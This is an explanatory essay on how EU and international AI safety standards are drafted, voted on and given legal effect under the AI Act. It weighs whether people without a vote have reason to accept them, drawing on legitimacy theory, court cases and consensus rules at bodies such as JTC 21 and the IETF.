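# How AI safety standards are made, and what makes them legitimate to people who cannot vote on them

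## What AI safety standards are and who decides on them

AI safety standards are technical documents that set out how to build, test and manage an AI system so that it causes less harm. The committees that write them usually include company engineers, consultants, academics, civil servants and campaigners. Standards are voluntary by default, but they gain force when a law refers to them or a customer writes them into a contract.

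The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, depends heavily on standards. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The standards largely define what counts as an adequate log or adequate oversight, so the committees that decide these points decide part of what the law requires in practice. Most of the people affected have no vote in the committees, and neither do many of the people who write the standards.

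Two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards* defines a standard as a document for common and repeated use that is based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. An AI company's own safety policy, however strict, is not a standard in this sense because no such body has approved it.

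*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that in European standards "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Changing one "shall" to "should" in a late draft therefore turns a requirement into a recommendation.

### Formats, tests and management systems

Some standards set a format, so that different systems can exchange data or an outsider can read it. A standard for AI logs could require every log to record the inputs, the outputs, the model's identity and version, and any outside tools the system called. Compliance is easy to check, because each field is either present or missing. But a log can meet the standard even if the system it describes is dangerous.

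Other standards set a test or a threshold. A standard for AI that helps triage patients could require a minimum sensitivity (the share of ill patients the system catches) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy ones it clears). Such thresholds are hard to agree on for AI because the same model can give different outputs for the same input, and a small shift in the data can cause a large drop in performance. The tolerable error also depends on the use, since a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want general AI standards to define families of tests and leave the thresholds to standards for particular sectors.

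A management standard prescribes how an organisation runs its work. EN 18286 is an example, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. It covers an AI provider's quality management system, meaning the procedures, responsibilities and checks the company uses to control what it makes. An auditor can confirm that a company has a testing procedure and follows it, yet still not know whether the product is safe enough.

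A critic outside the committee can demonstrate a flaw in a format or a test by breaking it or producing a counterexample. Whether a management requirement is too weak is mostly a matter of judgement, so the committee can more easily disagree with the critic.

### Who holds the vote

Standards bodies differ a good deal in who has the final say. The table sorts the main ones by that criterion.

| Who decides | Bodies | Example in AI |
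|---|---|---|
| Countries, through one national standards body each | SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the worldwide bodies ISO and IEC; JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC | ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems; EN 18286 |
| Member organisations | ETSI (European telecoms and digital standards); W3C (the web); industry consortia such as C2PA | ETSI's baseline security requirements for AI models; C2PA's format for signed records of how an image was made |
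| Individuals or companies, depending on the project | IEEE, a professional association of engineers | IEEE 7001 on the transparency of autonomous systems |
| Nobody formally: a chair judges whether there is "rough consensus" | IETF, which writes the internet's protocols | Signals with which publishers can state whether AI developers may use their pages |
| One agency, after public comments | NIST, a US government institute | The AI Risk Management Framework |

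ETSI only partly fits its row in the table. Its member organisations approve most of its documents, but national bodies vote on the ones that become European Standards.

Having no vote means something different in each row of the table. Nobody votes at the IETF, so everyone is in the same position. At NIST, everyone outside the agency is a commenter, whether a large AI laboratory or a private citizen. In the bodies where countries vote, a person without a vote may be an outsider who sends in one comment or an engineer who wrote half the draft.

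The European committee, JTC 21, has the task of adopting suitable texts from the worldwide committee, SC 42, as well as writing its own, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management, because the two differ in what they mean by "risk" and in what the management system is for. This is why there is a separate European text.

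### Four roles in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. Four kinds of participant contribute to its texts.

The voting members of JTC 21 are the national standards bodies, such as DIN for Germany. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, and CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) allows each country to send one common delegation to a joint committee. The delegates bring a national position that a "mirror committee" of interested parties has worked out at home. The chair and the secretary have no vote. Companies have no vote either, so a company that wants to influence the result has to persuade a national body.

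Experts in working groups draft the standards. National bodies appoint most of them, but under the rules they serve "in a personal capacity", so they do not formally speak for a country or an employer. They have no vote on adoption, but the rules advise them to know the national positions so that the voting members are less likely to reject the draft later.

Liaison organisations are outside bodies with a seat on the committee and access to its documents, but no vote. They can also appoint experts to the working groups, and so take a direct part in drafting the text. CEN-CENELEC's *Liaison Organization* lists industry consortia and EU-funded research projects among the eligible bodies. An applicant must first satisfy the management centre that CEN and CENELEC share in Brussels. The committee's voting members then decide whether to admit it in a four-week vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Training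 for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026).

The four Annex III organisations, which the EU funds to represent interests that tend to be weak in standards work, enter by a separate door as "partner organisations". Inside the committee their position is much the same: one observer, no vote, and the right to appoint experts. How much they do with it varies, on the European Commission's account:

- Small Business Standards (SBS), for small firms, holds the chair of the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
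- ANEC, for consumers, has experts in every working group.
- ETUC, for workers, leads a task group on inclusiveness and joins the technical discussions.
- ECOS, for the environment, mostly monitors.

Other civil society groups take part as well, among them the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

The Commission has seven officials in JTC 21 as observers. They attend meetings, explain the law and review drafts, but they neither write the text nor vote on it. The committee still has good reason to listen to them, because the Commission, unlike any other observer, later decides whether the finished standard will have legal effect. When its officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they objected to the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and the way the standards fitted together.

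Anyone else, including researchers, companies and members of the public, can read a draft once it is open for comment and send remarks to a national standards body. The national bodies collect these remarks and submit national positions, so they filter outside comments before JTC 21 deals with them.

### From request to Official Journal

A standard for the AI Act goes through eight stages. EU law sets the first stage, the last two and the standard's legal effect, while CEN and CENELEC's own rules set the middle stages.

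1. Request. The Commission asks for standards in a formal legal act, which CEN and CENELEC may accept or refuse. The current one, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. Drafting. A working group writes the text. The chair of the committee judges whether there is enough consensus to send it out.
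3. Public enquiry. For twelve weeks anyone may comment through the national bodies, and the national bodies also cast a vote on the draft.
4. Comment resolution. The committee has to evaluate the comments and decide what to do about each one. It may hand the work to a working group but stays responsible for the result.
5. Formal vote. The national bodies vote yes or no on the final text, without conditions. The January 2026 rules give them eight weeks. After a positive vote, only exceptional and limited technical changes are possible.
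6. Publication. Every country that the vote binds issues the text as an identical national standard and withdraws any national standard that conflicts with it.
7. Commission assessment. Officials check the text against the Act and the request. Their checklist asks, for instance, whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices.
8. Citation. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

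Drafting AI standards takes years. The Commission first requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to slides from JTC 21's secretariat (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). The committee missed the deadline, which the secretariat attributed to the novelty of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard before.

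Time pressure has since changed the procedure. Under the January 2026 rules, a committee may skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive and the committee has accepted no technical changes. CEN and CENELEC had already gone further for the AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures from October 2025 that put a small group of already active experts in charge of finishing the six most delayed drafts. When a draft passes its enquiry and skips the formal vote, the comments are held for the next version of the standard.

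A general reform is following. From the last quarter of 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* cuts the formal vote to four weeks. From early 2027, it makes direct publication, without a formal vote, the normal route after a positive enquiry, unless the committee agrees on technical changes. Outsiders never had a say in the formal vote, so they lose little when it is skipped. More worrying for them is the incentive for committees to put off substantive comments until the next revision, because accepting one will require an extra vote.

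### Presumption of conformity

Citation in the Official Journal brings a legal benefit called presumption of conformity. If a high-risk AI system complies with a cited standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. As the European Commission explains in its guidance on the Act, this shifts the burden of proof from the provider, which would otherwise have to show that its methods satisfy the law, to any authority that doubts they do.

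The law firm CMS stresses in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that the presumption is rebuttable and that authorities can still ask questions. The presumption also covers only the requirements the standard addresses, so a provider that follows a standard on logging gains no presumption that it meets the requirements on human oversight. An annex to each harmonised standard maps its clauses to articles of the Act.

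Compliance with the standard stays voluntary even then. A provider of hiring software may ignore the standard on risk management and devise its own method, but it would then have to defend that method point by point to an assessor who has never seen it and whose view is hard to predict. Bisconti and Galisai point out that without standards every provider would have to do this, and assessors would have little basis for comparing cases. A large company with a legal department might take this on, but for most others the standard is the obvious choice.

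The Act also gives providers of high-risk biometric systems a more tangible reason to apply the cited standards. Under Article 43, they must use an outside assessor unless they have fully applied those standards, in which case they may assess the system themselves.

EU legislators have treated the standards as close to indispensable. The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, when most of the standards were not ready. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the safety components of regulated products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the delay was meant to allow time to finish the standards. Legislators would have had much less reason to wait if providers could easily have complied without them.

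EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to complete the route. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the date of its citation in the Official Journal as 14 October 2026. A standard has no special legal status until it is cited. The European Commission took this position in reply to an inquiry opened in September 2025 by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission said that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law only once its reference is in the Official Journal, and that drafts and minutes do not form part of EU law at all. On this view, the text remains a private document during the months or years when outsiders have their best chance of changing it.

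## What could make a standard legitimate to people who had no vote

Suppose hiring software ranks a good applicant near the bottom, and its maker followed every standard the Commission has cited. The applicant had no vote on those standards. She could have sent comments to a national standards body during the public enquiry if she had known that JTC 21 existed. The question of legitimacy is whether she has any reason to accept rules made this way.

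Here, a rule is legitimate if people who did not choose it have good reason to accept it, even if they disagree with it. A driver who thinks a speed limit is too low can still have good reason to obey it, because an elected council set it or because it prevents accidents. Legitimacy also differs from popularity, since people tolerate some bad rules out of habit and resent some good ones.

### Input, throughput and output

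Writing about the EU in 1999, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf separated two grounds for accepting a rule. Input legitimacy comes from participation and representation, when people, or someone they chose, had a say in the rule. Output legitimacy comes from results, when the rule solves the problem well. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, uses Abraham Lincoln's phrase to describe input as government by and of the people and output as government for the people. She adds throughput, or governance with the people, which depends on how well an institution works between receiving demands and issuing decisions.

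Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge throughput legitimacy by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. Accountability, the most demanding of these, requires that decision-makers give information about what they did, that others can discuss it, and that misconduct can be penalized. A standards committee would meet this test if it published its answer to each comment, defended the answer when challenged, and could be penalized for brushing aside a serious objection.

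On the usual view, good results can make up for little participation, and public approval can make up for poor results. Schmidt and Wood argue that good procedure can't make up for a lack of participation or for poor results, although bad procedure can discredit both participation and results. This is a problem for standards bodies, because they mostly offer outsiders procedure. Scharpf thought the EU's legitimacy had to rest mainly on its results, since it lacked the shared identity that makes people accept being outvoted. A worldwide standards committee has even less shared identity to rely on than the EU.

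Schmidt admits that input and throughput are hard to tell apart when people contribute without a vote. An interest group working inside the process can count as throughput, while the same group presenting its members' demands can count as input. A practical test is whether the committee can ignore the contribution without consequences. If it can, it has consulted the contributor but has not given her a say.

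### The WTO's six principles

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the nearest thing to an official test of a good standards procedure. Its rules push governments to build on international standards, so its members needed a way to decide which standards count as international. Their committee on technical barriers to trade agreed on six principles in 2000 and reconfirmed its position in 2009, according to the International Trade Centre's *International standards*. Weiss (2016), writing for the American standards body ASTM, stresses that under this decision a standard is international because of the process used to make it, regardless of the name of the body behind it.

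| Principle | What it asks of a standards body | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Make essential information on plans, drafts and results easy to obtain, and leave enough time for written comments | Throughput |
| Openness | Admit the relevant bodies of all WTO members without discrimination, at every stage | Input for countries, throughput for others |
| Impartiality and consensus | Give those bodies a real chance to contribute, and favour no supplier, country or region | Throughput |
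| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to regulatory and market needs and to scientific progress | Output |
| Coherence | Avoid duplicating or contradicting other international standards | Output |
| Development dimension | Help developing countries to take part in practice | Input |

The principles do little for the job applicant. *What does the WTO require of standardisation?*, an English text on the page of the Chinese standards committee SAC/TC265, opens membership to the "relevant bodies" of WTO members, which in practice usually means national standards bodies. Her country gets a seat, but its delegation has no obligation to consult her. The transparency principle covers more people, since it entitles all interested parties to information. Even so, a committee could satisfy all six principles with delegations made up entirely of engineers from the industry the standard is supposed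 to restrain.

### The case against private standard-setting

Critics of the AI Act's reliance on standards want more than a sound procedure. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, made the case early, when the Act was still a proposal, and several legal scholars have since added to it. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. A standard cited in the Official Journal has legal effect.
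2. AI standards settle questions of value, such as how much residual risk is acceptable or which measure of fairness counts.
3. Anyone who settles such questions for other people needs their authorisation or has to answer to them.
4. Private standards bodies have no such authorisation and do not answer to the people affected.

If all four premises are true, the parts of a standard that settle questions of value lack legitimacy, but the argument doesn't apply to the purely technical parts. Defenders of the system have a serious reply to each premise.

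### Legal effect and the James Elliott case

Providers don't have to use a harmonised standard, because they may show in some other way that they comply with the law. If a standard binds no one, the people who write it need no one's permission. But the James Elliott Construction case, a dispute over crushed stone, cast doubt on the idea that standards are non-binding. *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* (van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin, 2017) recalls that their non-binding nature had seemed self-evident only a few years earlier.

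The builder James Elliott Construction laid the floors of a youth centre in Dublin on stone from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, and the repairs cost the builder €1.5 million. An Irish court found that pyrite, a mineral in the stone, had caused the damage, and that the stone failed the Irish version of EN 13242, a harmonised standard, particularly in its sulphur content. On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether it had the power to interpret such a standard, given that a private body had written it.

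The CJEU held in 2016 that a cited standard "forms part of EU law". The Court reasoned that a product that complies with the standard gains the presumption of conformity and may therefore circulate throughout the EU, and that nobody can tell whether a product has that presumption without consulting the standard. The Court accepted that manufacturers could prove compliance by other means but held that this did not remove the standard's legal effects. Private authorship did not remove them either, because the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work, and the effects depended on the Commission publishing the standard's reference.

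The Court's formal ruling was narrower than its reasoning, establishing only that the Court may interpret a cited standard when a national court asks it to. According to EU Law Radar's summary, national law still decides whether the standard supplies an implied term in a private contract. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) reads the phrase about EU law as concerning only the Court's jurisdiction in such referrals. That reading is now hard to defend, because the Court has since relied on the same idea in a dispute about access to documents.

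Even providers have less freedom to depart from the standard than it seems, because following it is usually easier and safer. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that the general requirements in EU product laws are often unsuitable for direct application. Under the draft Act they analysed, providers who chose their own approach to risk management still had to take the harmonised standards into account.

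The reply also overlooks the people affected by the product. The provider of hiring software chooses whether to follow the standard, but that choice also affects the job applicant. Her national parliament may be unable to help her, either. The CJEU noted that member states may not impose additional requirements on construction products that comply with harmonised standards, and that Germany had lost a case over this in 2014. If the same logic holds under the AI Act, a country that found a cited standard too weak could not simply add a stricter rule on the points the standard covers. The premise about legal effect therefore still holds, at least once a standard has been cited.

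### Public.Resource.Org and the right to read a standard

If a standard is part of the law, it seems odd that people have to pay to read it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius put the usual price at a few hundred euros per standard. Two organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards. The Commission refused, saying disclosure would harm commercial interests, including copyright. The EU's General Court sided with the Commission in 2021, but the CJEU's Grand Chamber set that judgment aside on 5 March 2024 (FRA, *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment*).

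The CJEU found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards, because their legal effects made them part of EU law and the rule of law requires free access to the law. The European Commission now accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards with this status. Standards bodies dislike the ruling because they fund their work partly by selling the texts, and ISO and IEC responded with a court action. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues think the dispute leaves the future of the current model uncertain (*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, 2025).

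The Court did not say whether the public may also see how a standard came about. The European Ombudsman wrote in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The European Commission reads the ruling as covering only cited standards. It adds that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that it must therefore refuse requests for them unless there is an overriding public interest.

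Which view should prevail depends on what free access is for. The final text is enough if people only need to know the rules that apply to them. To hold the people who wrote the rules to account, they also need to know who argued for what, which the final text does not record. The 2024 ruling rests mainly on the first purpose. It gives the job applicant a right to read the standard that the software followed, which helps her contest a decision, but she can read it only after it is too late to influence the text.

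### Value choices in technical text

Much of any AI standard is reassuringly routine. It defines terms, describes how to draw a test sample or lists what the documentation should contain. Defenders can fairly say that legislators have already made the value choices and that the committee works out how to measure compliance. The law also limits what a committee can add. *It's complicated*, a 2025 paper on fairness in the AI Act, gives the example of a law that requires discrimination tests for a system's input data but not its outputs. The paper concludes that a standard could not necessarily extend the tests to outputs, though standards sometimes do go further than the law.

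Committees also tend to avoid controversy. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) observes that EU standards work typically avoids hard normative questions, and Lewis and colleagues find that ethics and fundamental rights end up in technical reports that set no requirements. Someone still has to answer the questions a committee leaves open. For example, if the standard on accuracy names a metric but no minimum score, each provider picks its own minimum, and the people affected have even less influence over a provider than over a committee.

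Measurement cannot settle every question, including what counts as fair. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and software selects exactly the 60 men and 30 women who meet the job's criteria. This is perfectly fair by one common measure, because every qualified applicant is selected regardless of sex, but unfair by another, because men are twice as likely to be selected. To select 45% of each group, the software would have to reject 15 qualified men and accept 15 unqualified women. More data would not resolve this conflict, so people who write either measure into a standard are choosing one idea of fairness over another. The conflict is worse if the criteria themselves reflect past discrimination.

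Ordinary product safety standards already involve value choices because, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note, they contain judgements about acceptable risk under uncertainty. The AI Act extends the use of standards to fundamental rights. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to attest to compliance with these rights. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, doubts that standards bodies have either the expertise or the legitimacy to interpret them.

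*Standardised bias?* describes the resulting dilemma for CEN and CENELEC. They can decide the open questions themselves, arguably without the legitimacy to do so, or they can seek consensus among groups whose interests diverge, which may be impossible while methods for detecting bias remain unsettled. The Commission's checklist makes this harder because it calls for standards that leave no room for arbitrary choices but also avoid interpreting legal requirements. A committee can hardly do both when the law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

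One answer would be to keep fundamental rights out of standards altogether, but Ho-Dac (2023) disagrees in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*. She shares much of the criticism of the process and notes that standards do not go through democratic debate. However, she argues that the Act treats infringements of rights as a risk to be managed, so a risk management standard that ignored them would fail at its task. Engineers may also learn from the standard that their design affects someone's rights. This seems right, but it strengthens the second premise, because a standard that does its job under this Act will contain some value choices.

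### Authorisation through the Commission

Defenders can concede all of this and still argue that the standards get their authority from elected institutions. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states passed the Act. The Commission requests the standards, follows the drafting and reviews the result before citing it. Parliament or a member state can then formally object. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove unsatisfactory, although it told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so.

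This is the best of the four replies. Most detailed public rules, from food additives to building codes, are made through a similar chain of delegation, and few voters could name the officials involved. Nobody demands that everyone affected by a rule on food colouring get a vote on it. Such a chain can satisfy the third premise as long as each link has real control over the next.

Official control is weakest over a standard's technical content. The Commission says it checks whether a standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law, and that once these conditions are met it has no power to interfere with the technical content. Suppose the Act calls for an acceptable level of risk and a draft standard names a figure. Officials can reject a figure that is plainly too lax, but the committee's choice stands if it is between two defensible figures, and this is the choice the critics worry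 about.

Parliament has even less control. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that it has no binding veto over harmonised standards, and when it objects after a standard has been cited, the Commission decides what to do. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin report that Parliament called for more control and accountability in European standardisation in July 2017, after the James Elliott judgment and well before the AI Act.

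EU law lets an EU institution hand only limited powers to an outside body, under a doctrine named after the *Meroni* judgments of 1958. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that value-laden AI standards could bring the EU's standards system into conflict with this doctrine. The system relies on the courts not scrutinising CEN and CENELEC, because they are private bodies. If the courts can scrutinise them, the arrangement risks counting as an unlawful transfer of the Commission's rule-making power. In 2016 the CJEU claimed the power to interpret a standard, but it stressed how closely the Commission had supervised the work. The Commission now stresses that the content belongs to the standards bodies. Both descriptions may be accurate, but together they leave nobody in public office clearly responsible for a contested threshold.

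*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats the delegation as lawful but raises a practical doubt about it. Specification overfitting occurs when a system does well on the prescribed metric at the expense of the goal behind it, as when hiring software meets a fairness target by rejecting qualified people at random. The effects of choosing a metric are harder to predict for AI than in many other technical fields, so a reviewer who approves a metric may also approve consequences that nobody foresaw. The paper raises the question of whether people harmed in this way would have adequate redress.

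### Participation in place of votes

The last reply is that people without a vote can still take part by sending comments or working through funded organisations that draft alongside industry. A vote would have given the job applicant little influence, since her country has one delegation among 34. A well-argued comment can change a clause, and an expert who writes the first draft of a section may shape it more than most voting members do.

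Participation improves a text and forces a committee to hear arguments its members might not have thought of. But it favours people with time and money. Lewis and colleagues note that most participants in standards work come from large multinational companies that can keep teams of experienced experts, while charities, small firms and academics struggle to keep up. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that most affected communities have no experience of standardisation and may have no organisation at EU level to speak for them.

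In *Now that the AI Act has been politically agreed, what's next?*, Shaw (2024) draws on her work in JTC 21 for Equinet, a liaison organisation. She describes an overload of documents, registration requirements and meetings that are hard for newcomers to navigate. She recommends engaging civil society more widely and deeply, which she thinks could make the standards more legitimate.

Access also depends on decisions made before drafting begins. The Commission left ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, out of its request for AI standards. Cantero Gamito, a legal scholar who has studied that exclusion, links the protection of fundamental rights to a more inclusive and transparent way of setting standards. Whoever chooses a standards body also chooses the admission and voting rules that come with it, and outsiders cannot comment on that choice through the body's own procedures.

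Participation can therefore do some of what a vote does, by supplying information and reasons and exposing bad arguments. It cannot authorise the outcome on behalf of people who were absent, because nobody chose the participants to speak for them. A consumer expert in JTC 21 may understand the applicant's interests better than her member of parliament does, but the applicant cannot remove the expert for getting them wrong. Schmidt and Wood make this point about throughput in general, and it means that the fourth premise is true of the committees taken alone. The defence has to rely on the Commission and Parliament for authorisation, and it is weakest where they have little control over content.

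### A log format, a risk threshold and an imported standard

How much any of this matters depends on the standard. If a standard only specifies which events an AI system logs and in what order, a good result is nearly enough to make it legitimate. The applicant has little reason to care who voted on the order of the fields. She needs a log that an outside investigator can read, and anyone with a sample file can check whether it is readable.

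The choice of fields in a log can leave some people without the records they need. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe the logging duties that the draft Act set for biometric systems, which included recording the input data that led to a match. A log with only those inputs would not help someone the system had wrongly failed to recognise. The people most likely to notice this gap are those who would one day need the missing record, or their lawyers. Open comment can therefore improve a format considerably, even when the commenters have no vote, because a committee can easily add a field once someone has explained why it matters.

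An acceptable level of risk is much harder. Suppose that 10,000 people use a medical triage system and 500 of them are seriously ill. At one setting, the system catches 98% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy, so it misses 10 ill people and sends 950 healthy ones for needless examinations. A stricter setting catches 99% but flags 20% of the healthy, so it misses 5 ill people and causes 1,900 needless examinations. The choice is between missing five more ill people and doing 950 more needless examinations, which also take doctors' time away from others.

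Output legitimacy cannot settle this, because people have to agree on how to weigh the two harms before they can say which result is better. A fair procedure helps by making the committee state the trade-off openly and hear from patients as well as hospitals. The decision itself should still come from someone whom patients can hold responsible, such as a legislature or a health regulator. Bisconti and Galisai would leave thresholds to standards for particular sectors, which brings in people who know the medicine but does not by itself give them a mandate. A committee's threshold still has one clear advantage over having no standard, because without a standard the company that sells the system would choose the setting with no public enquiry.

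The third example is a country that never took part. Its standards body has no AI experts and no seat on SC 42, the worldwide AI committee, and its health ministry wants to check imported triage software. Under the treaty in the WTO's *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2014), governments must base such checks on relevant international guides where these exist. A government may depart from the guides if they are inappropriate for its country, for instance because of health protection or basic infrastructure problems, but it must explain why if asked. Members must also play a full part in preparing the guides "within the limits of their resources", and must help developing countries participate if asked, on terms both sides agree to.

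The people of this country had very little input. Their government accepted the treaty, probably long before SC 42 started its AI work in 2018, and such general consent hardly amounts to agreeing to a triage threshold. The principle of openness kept a seat available, but that is no use to a body that cannot staff it. Europeans have a milder form of the same complaint. JTC 21 can adopt texts from SC 42, and Lewis and colleagues warn that SC 42's worldwide membership dilutes the influence of weaker European groups. Shaw considers it politically unacceptable to adopt international standards that Europeans' democratic and social interests did not adequately shape.

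Good results could make up for some of this, but the ministry cannot assume the standard will work well. A test that developers validated on patients in rich countries may miss illnesses that are common elsewhere, or require equipment that local clinics lack. The treaty's exceptions would allow the ministry to deviate from the standard, but to justify doing so it would need much the same expertise it lacked when the committee was drafting. The most useful help would be money and staff to run the prescribed tests on local patients and publish the results. Local people could then use those results to decide whether to accept the standard or ask their government to depart from it.

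## What consensus means and how votes are counted

Standards bodies claim that their texts have consensus, which requires more than majority support. This should interest the job applicant and the health ministry, because a committee that must settle objections before it goes ahead might have to settle theirs. How much this helps them depends on which objections count and who decides whether the committee has settled them.

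ISO and IEC's Guide 2, a vocabulary for standards work that CEN and CENELEC also use, defines consensus as general agreement in which no "important part of the concerned interests" keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. The committee must also have tried to take everyone's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. Guide 2 adds that consensus need not mean unanimity.

### Sustained, substantial and important

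Each of the key words leaves room for judgement. The ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for ISO and IEC committees, explained some of them in the edition that applied until October 2026. Opposition counted as sustained if someone voiced it at a minuted meeting, an important interest maintained it, and it was incompatible with what the rest of the committee agreed on. An expert who raised a problem once and then missed the meetings where the committee discussed it could therefore lose the objection by default.

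Guide 2 does not define a substantial issue. Changing "shall" to "should" in a clause on logging is clearly substantial, unlike moving a comma, but people disagree about the cases in between. An engineer may see the choice between two fairness measures as a detail to leave to each provider, while a discrimination lawyer may think it is the main question to settle in the standard.

The most useful word in the definition for outsiders is "interests". The definition bases consensus on interests rather than the number of people or votes, and it does not require an interest to have a vote. ETUC has only one observer in JTC 21, but it speaks for workers, whom hiring software affects more than almost anyone. Its opposition could reasonably count for more than that of a dozen experts from similar companies. But the Directives left the committee's leadership to decide, case by case, which interests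 matter, so ETUC can argue that its opposition should carry this weight but has no guarantee that it will.

The leadership also judges whether the committee has reached consensus. If it finds sustained opposition, it must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but it does not have to succeed, and the objector has no veto. An objector who thinks the leadership judged wrongly can appeal.

Consensus requires more than a majority but less than unanimity. A 16 to 14 split is not consensus, but a committee of 30 can reach consensus with one member still opposed, provided it has dealt with that member's reasons. Silence is harder to interpret, since members who say nothing may agree, may not have read the draft, or may have given up.

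### Rough consensus at the IETF

The IETF has thought harder about these problems than most standards bodies because it cannot settle disagreements by vote. It has no formal members, so nobody could say who would be entitled to vote. The chairs of each working group instead judge whether there is "rough consensus", which lets the group go ahead even if someone still objects. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how chairs should make that judgement.

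His main rule is that a group must address every objection but need not accommodate it. Suppose someone objects that protocol X is clumsier than protocol Y. The group may agree that this is a drawback and still choose X, because its engineers have already written a lot of similar code and Y is untested. If the chair finds that the group has truly weighed the point, there is rough consensus, and the objector should get a reasoned explanation.

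One of Resnick's examples shows how little the numbers matter. Over 100 people support a protocol, and about five object that it will congest the network and has no way to slow down when it does. If nobody answers the objection, there is no consensus, even if 100 people write in to say the document is ready.

In Resnick's second example, about half a dozen experts do all the work of a small group. One of them wants a more elegant algorithm, and the others reply that the existing one works and carries less risk. He then recruits 100 people, mostly from his own company, to post messages in favour of his algorithm. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. Five people now support the existing algorithm and 100 oppose it, but the chair may still declare rough consensus for it, because the group has answered the only objection anyone has explained.

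A side therefore weakens its case when it fails to give an answer it owes. In the first example, the majority has not dealt with the congestion problem. In the second, the 100 recruits cannot say what the experts overlooked. Resnick also does not treat silence as support, because a group has no useful consensus on a proposal that nobody objects to but nobody cares about.

He also warns chairs about two kinds of false agreement. One is capitulation, when tired objectors give up and let the others have their way. The other is horse-trading, when two people each drop their objection to the other's proposal, so the flaws in both proposals end up in the text. He advises chairs to avoid capitulation by asking who cannot live with an option, and why, instead of who likes it. Chairs sometimes ask people to hum to get a sense of the room, partly because a show of hands looks too much like a vote.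 They should use the hum to decide where to start the discussion, not to end it.

Resnick's account is as much an ideal as a description of practice. He admits that the IETF often lets the majority win without considering minority concerns. An October 2013 review of his draft objected that it changed the IETF's practice rather than clarifying it, since older rules said that the "dominant view" should generally prevail. Resnick's text is informational, so nobody is required to follow it. Under his version, a company can't win by sending more supporters, but the chairs have a great deal of power because they judge whether a technical objection has been answered well enough.

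### The IETF's AI preference signals

A current example is the IETF's working group on AI preferences, known as AIPREF, which was set up in January 2025 to give publishers a standard way to tell automated systems how they may use a web page. A publisher might attach the line "train-ai=n, search=y", which would mean that developers should not train AI models on the page but search engines may list it. The group was due to deliver by August 2025, according to the group history in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*.

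Open Future (2026), the organisation of one of the draft's two editors, reports that a design meeting in London left the impression that the group was close to consensus. But two positions at that meeting had proved irreconcilable, and participants had rushed the discussion of a category for AI inference (running a trained model on a page, as opposed to training on it). The editors kept a broad category and later renamed it "ai-use".

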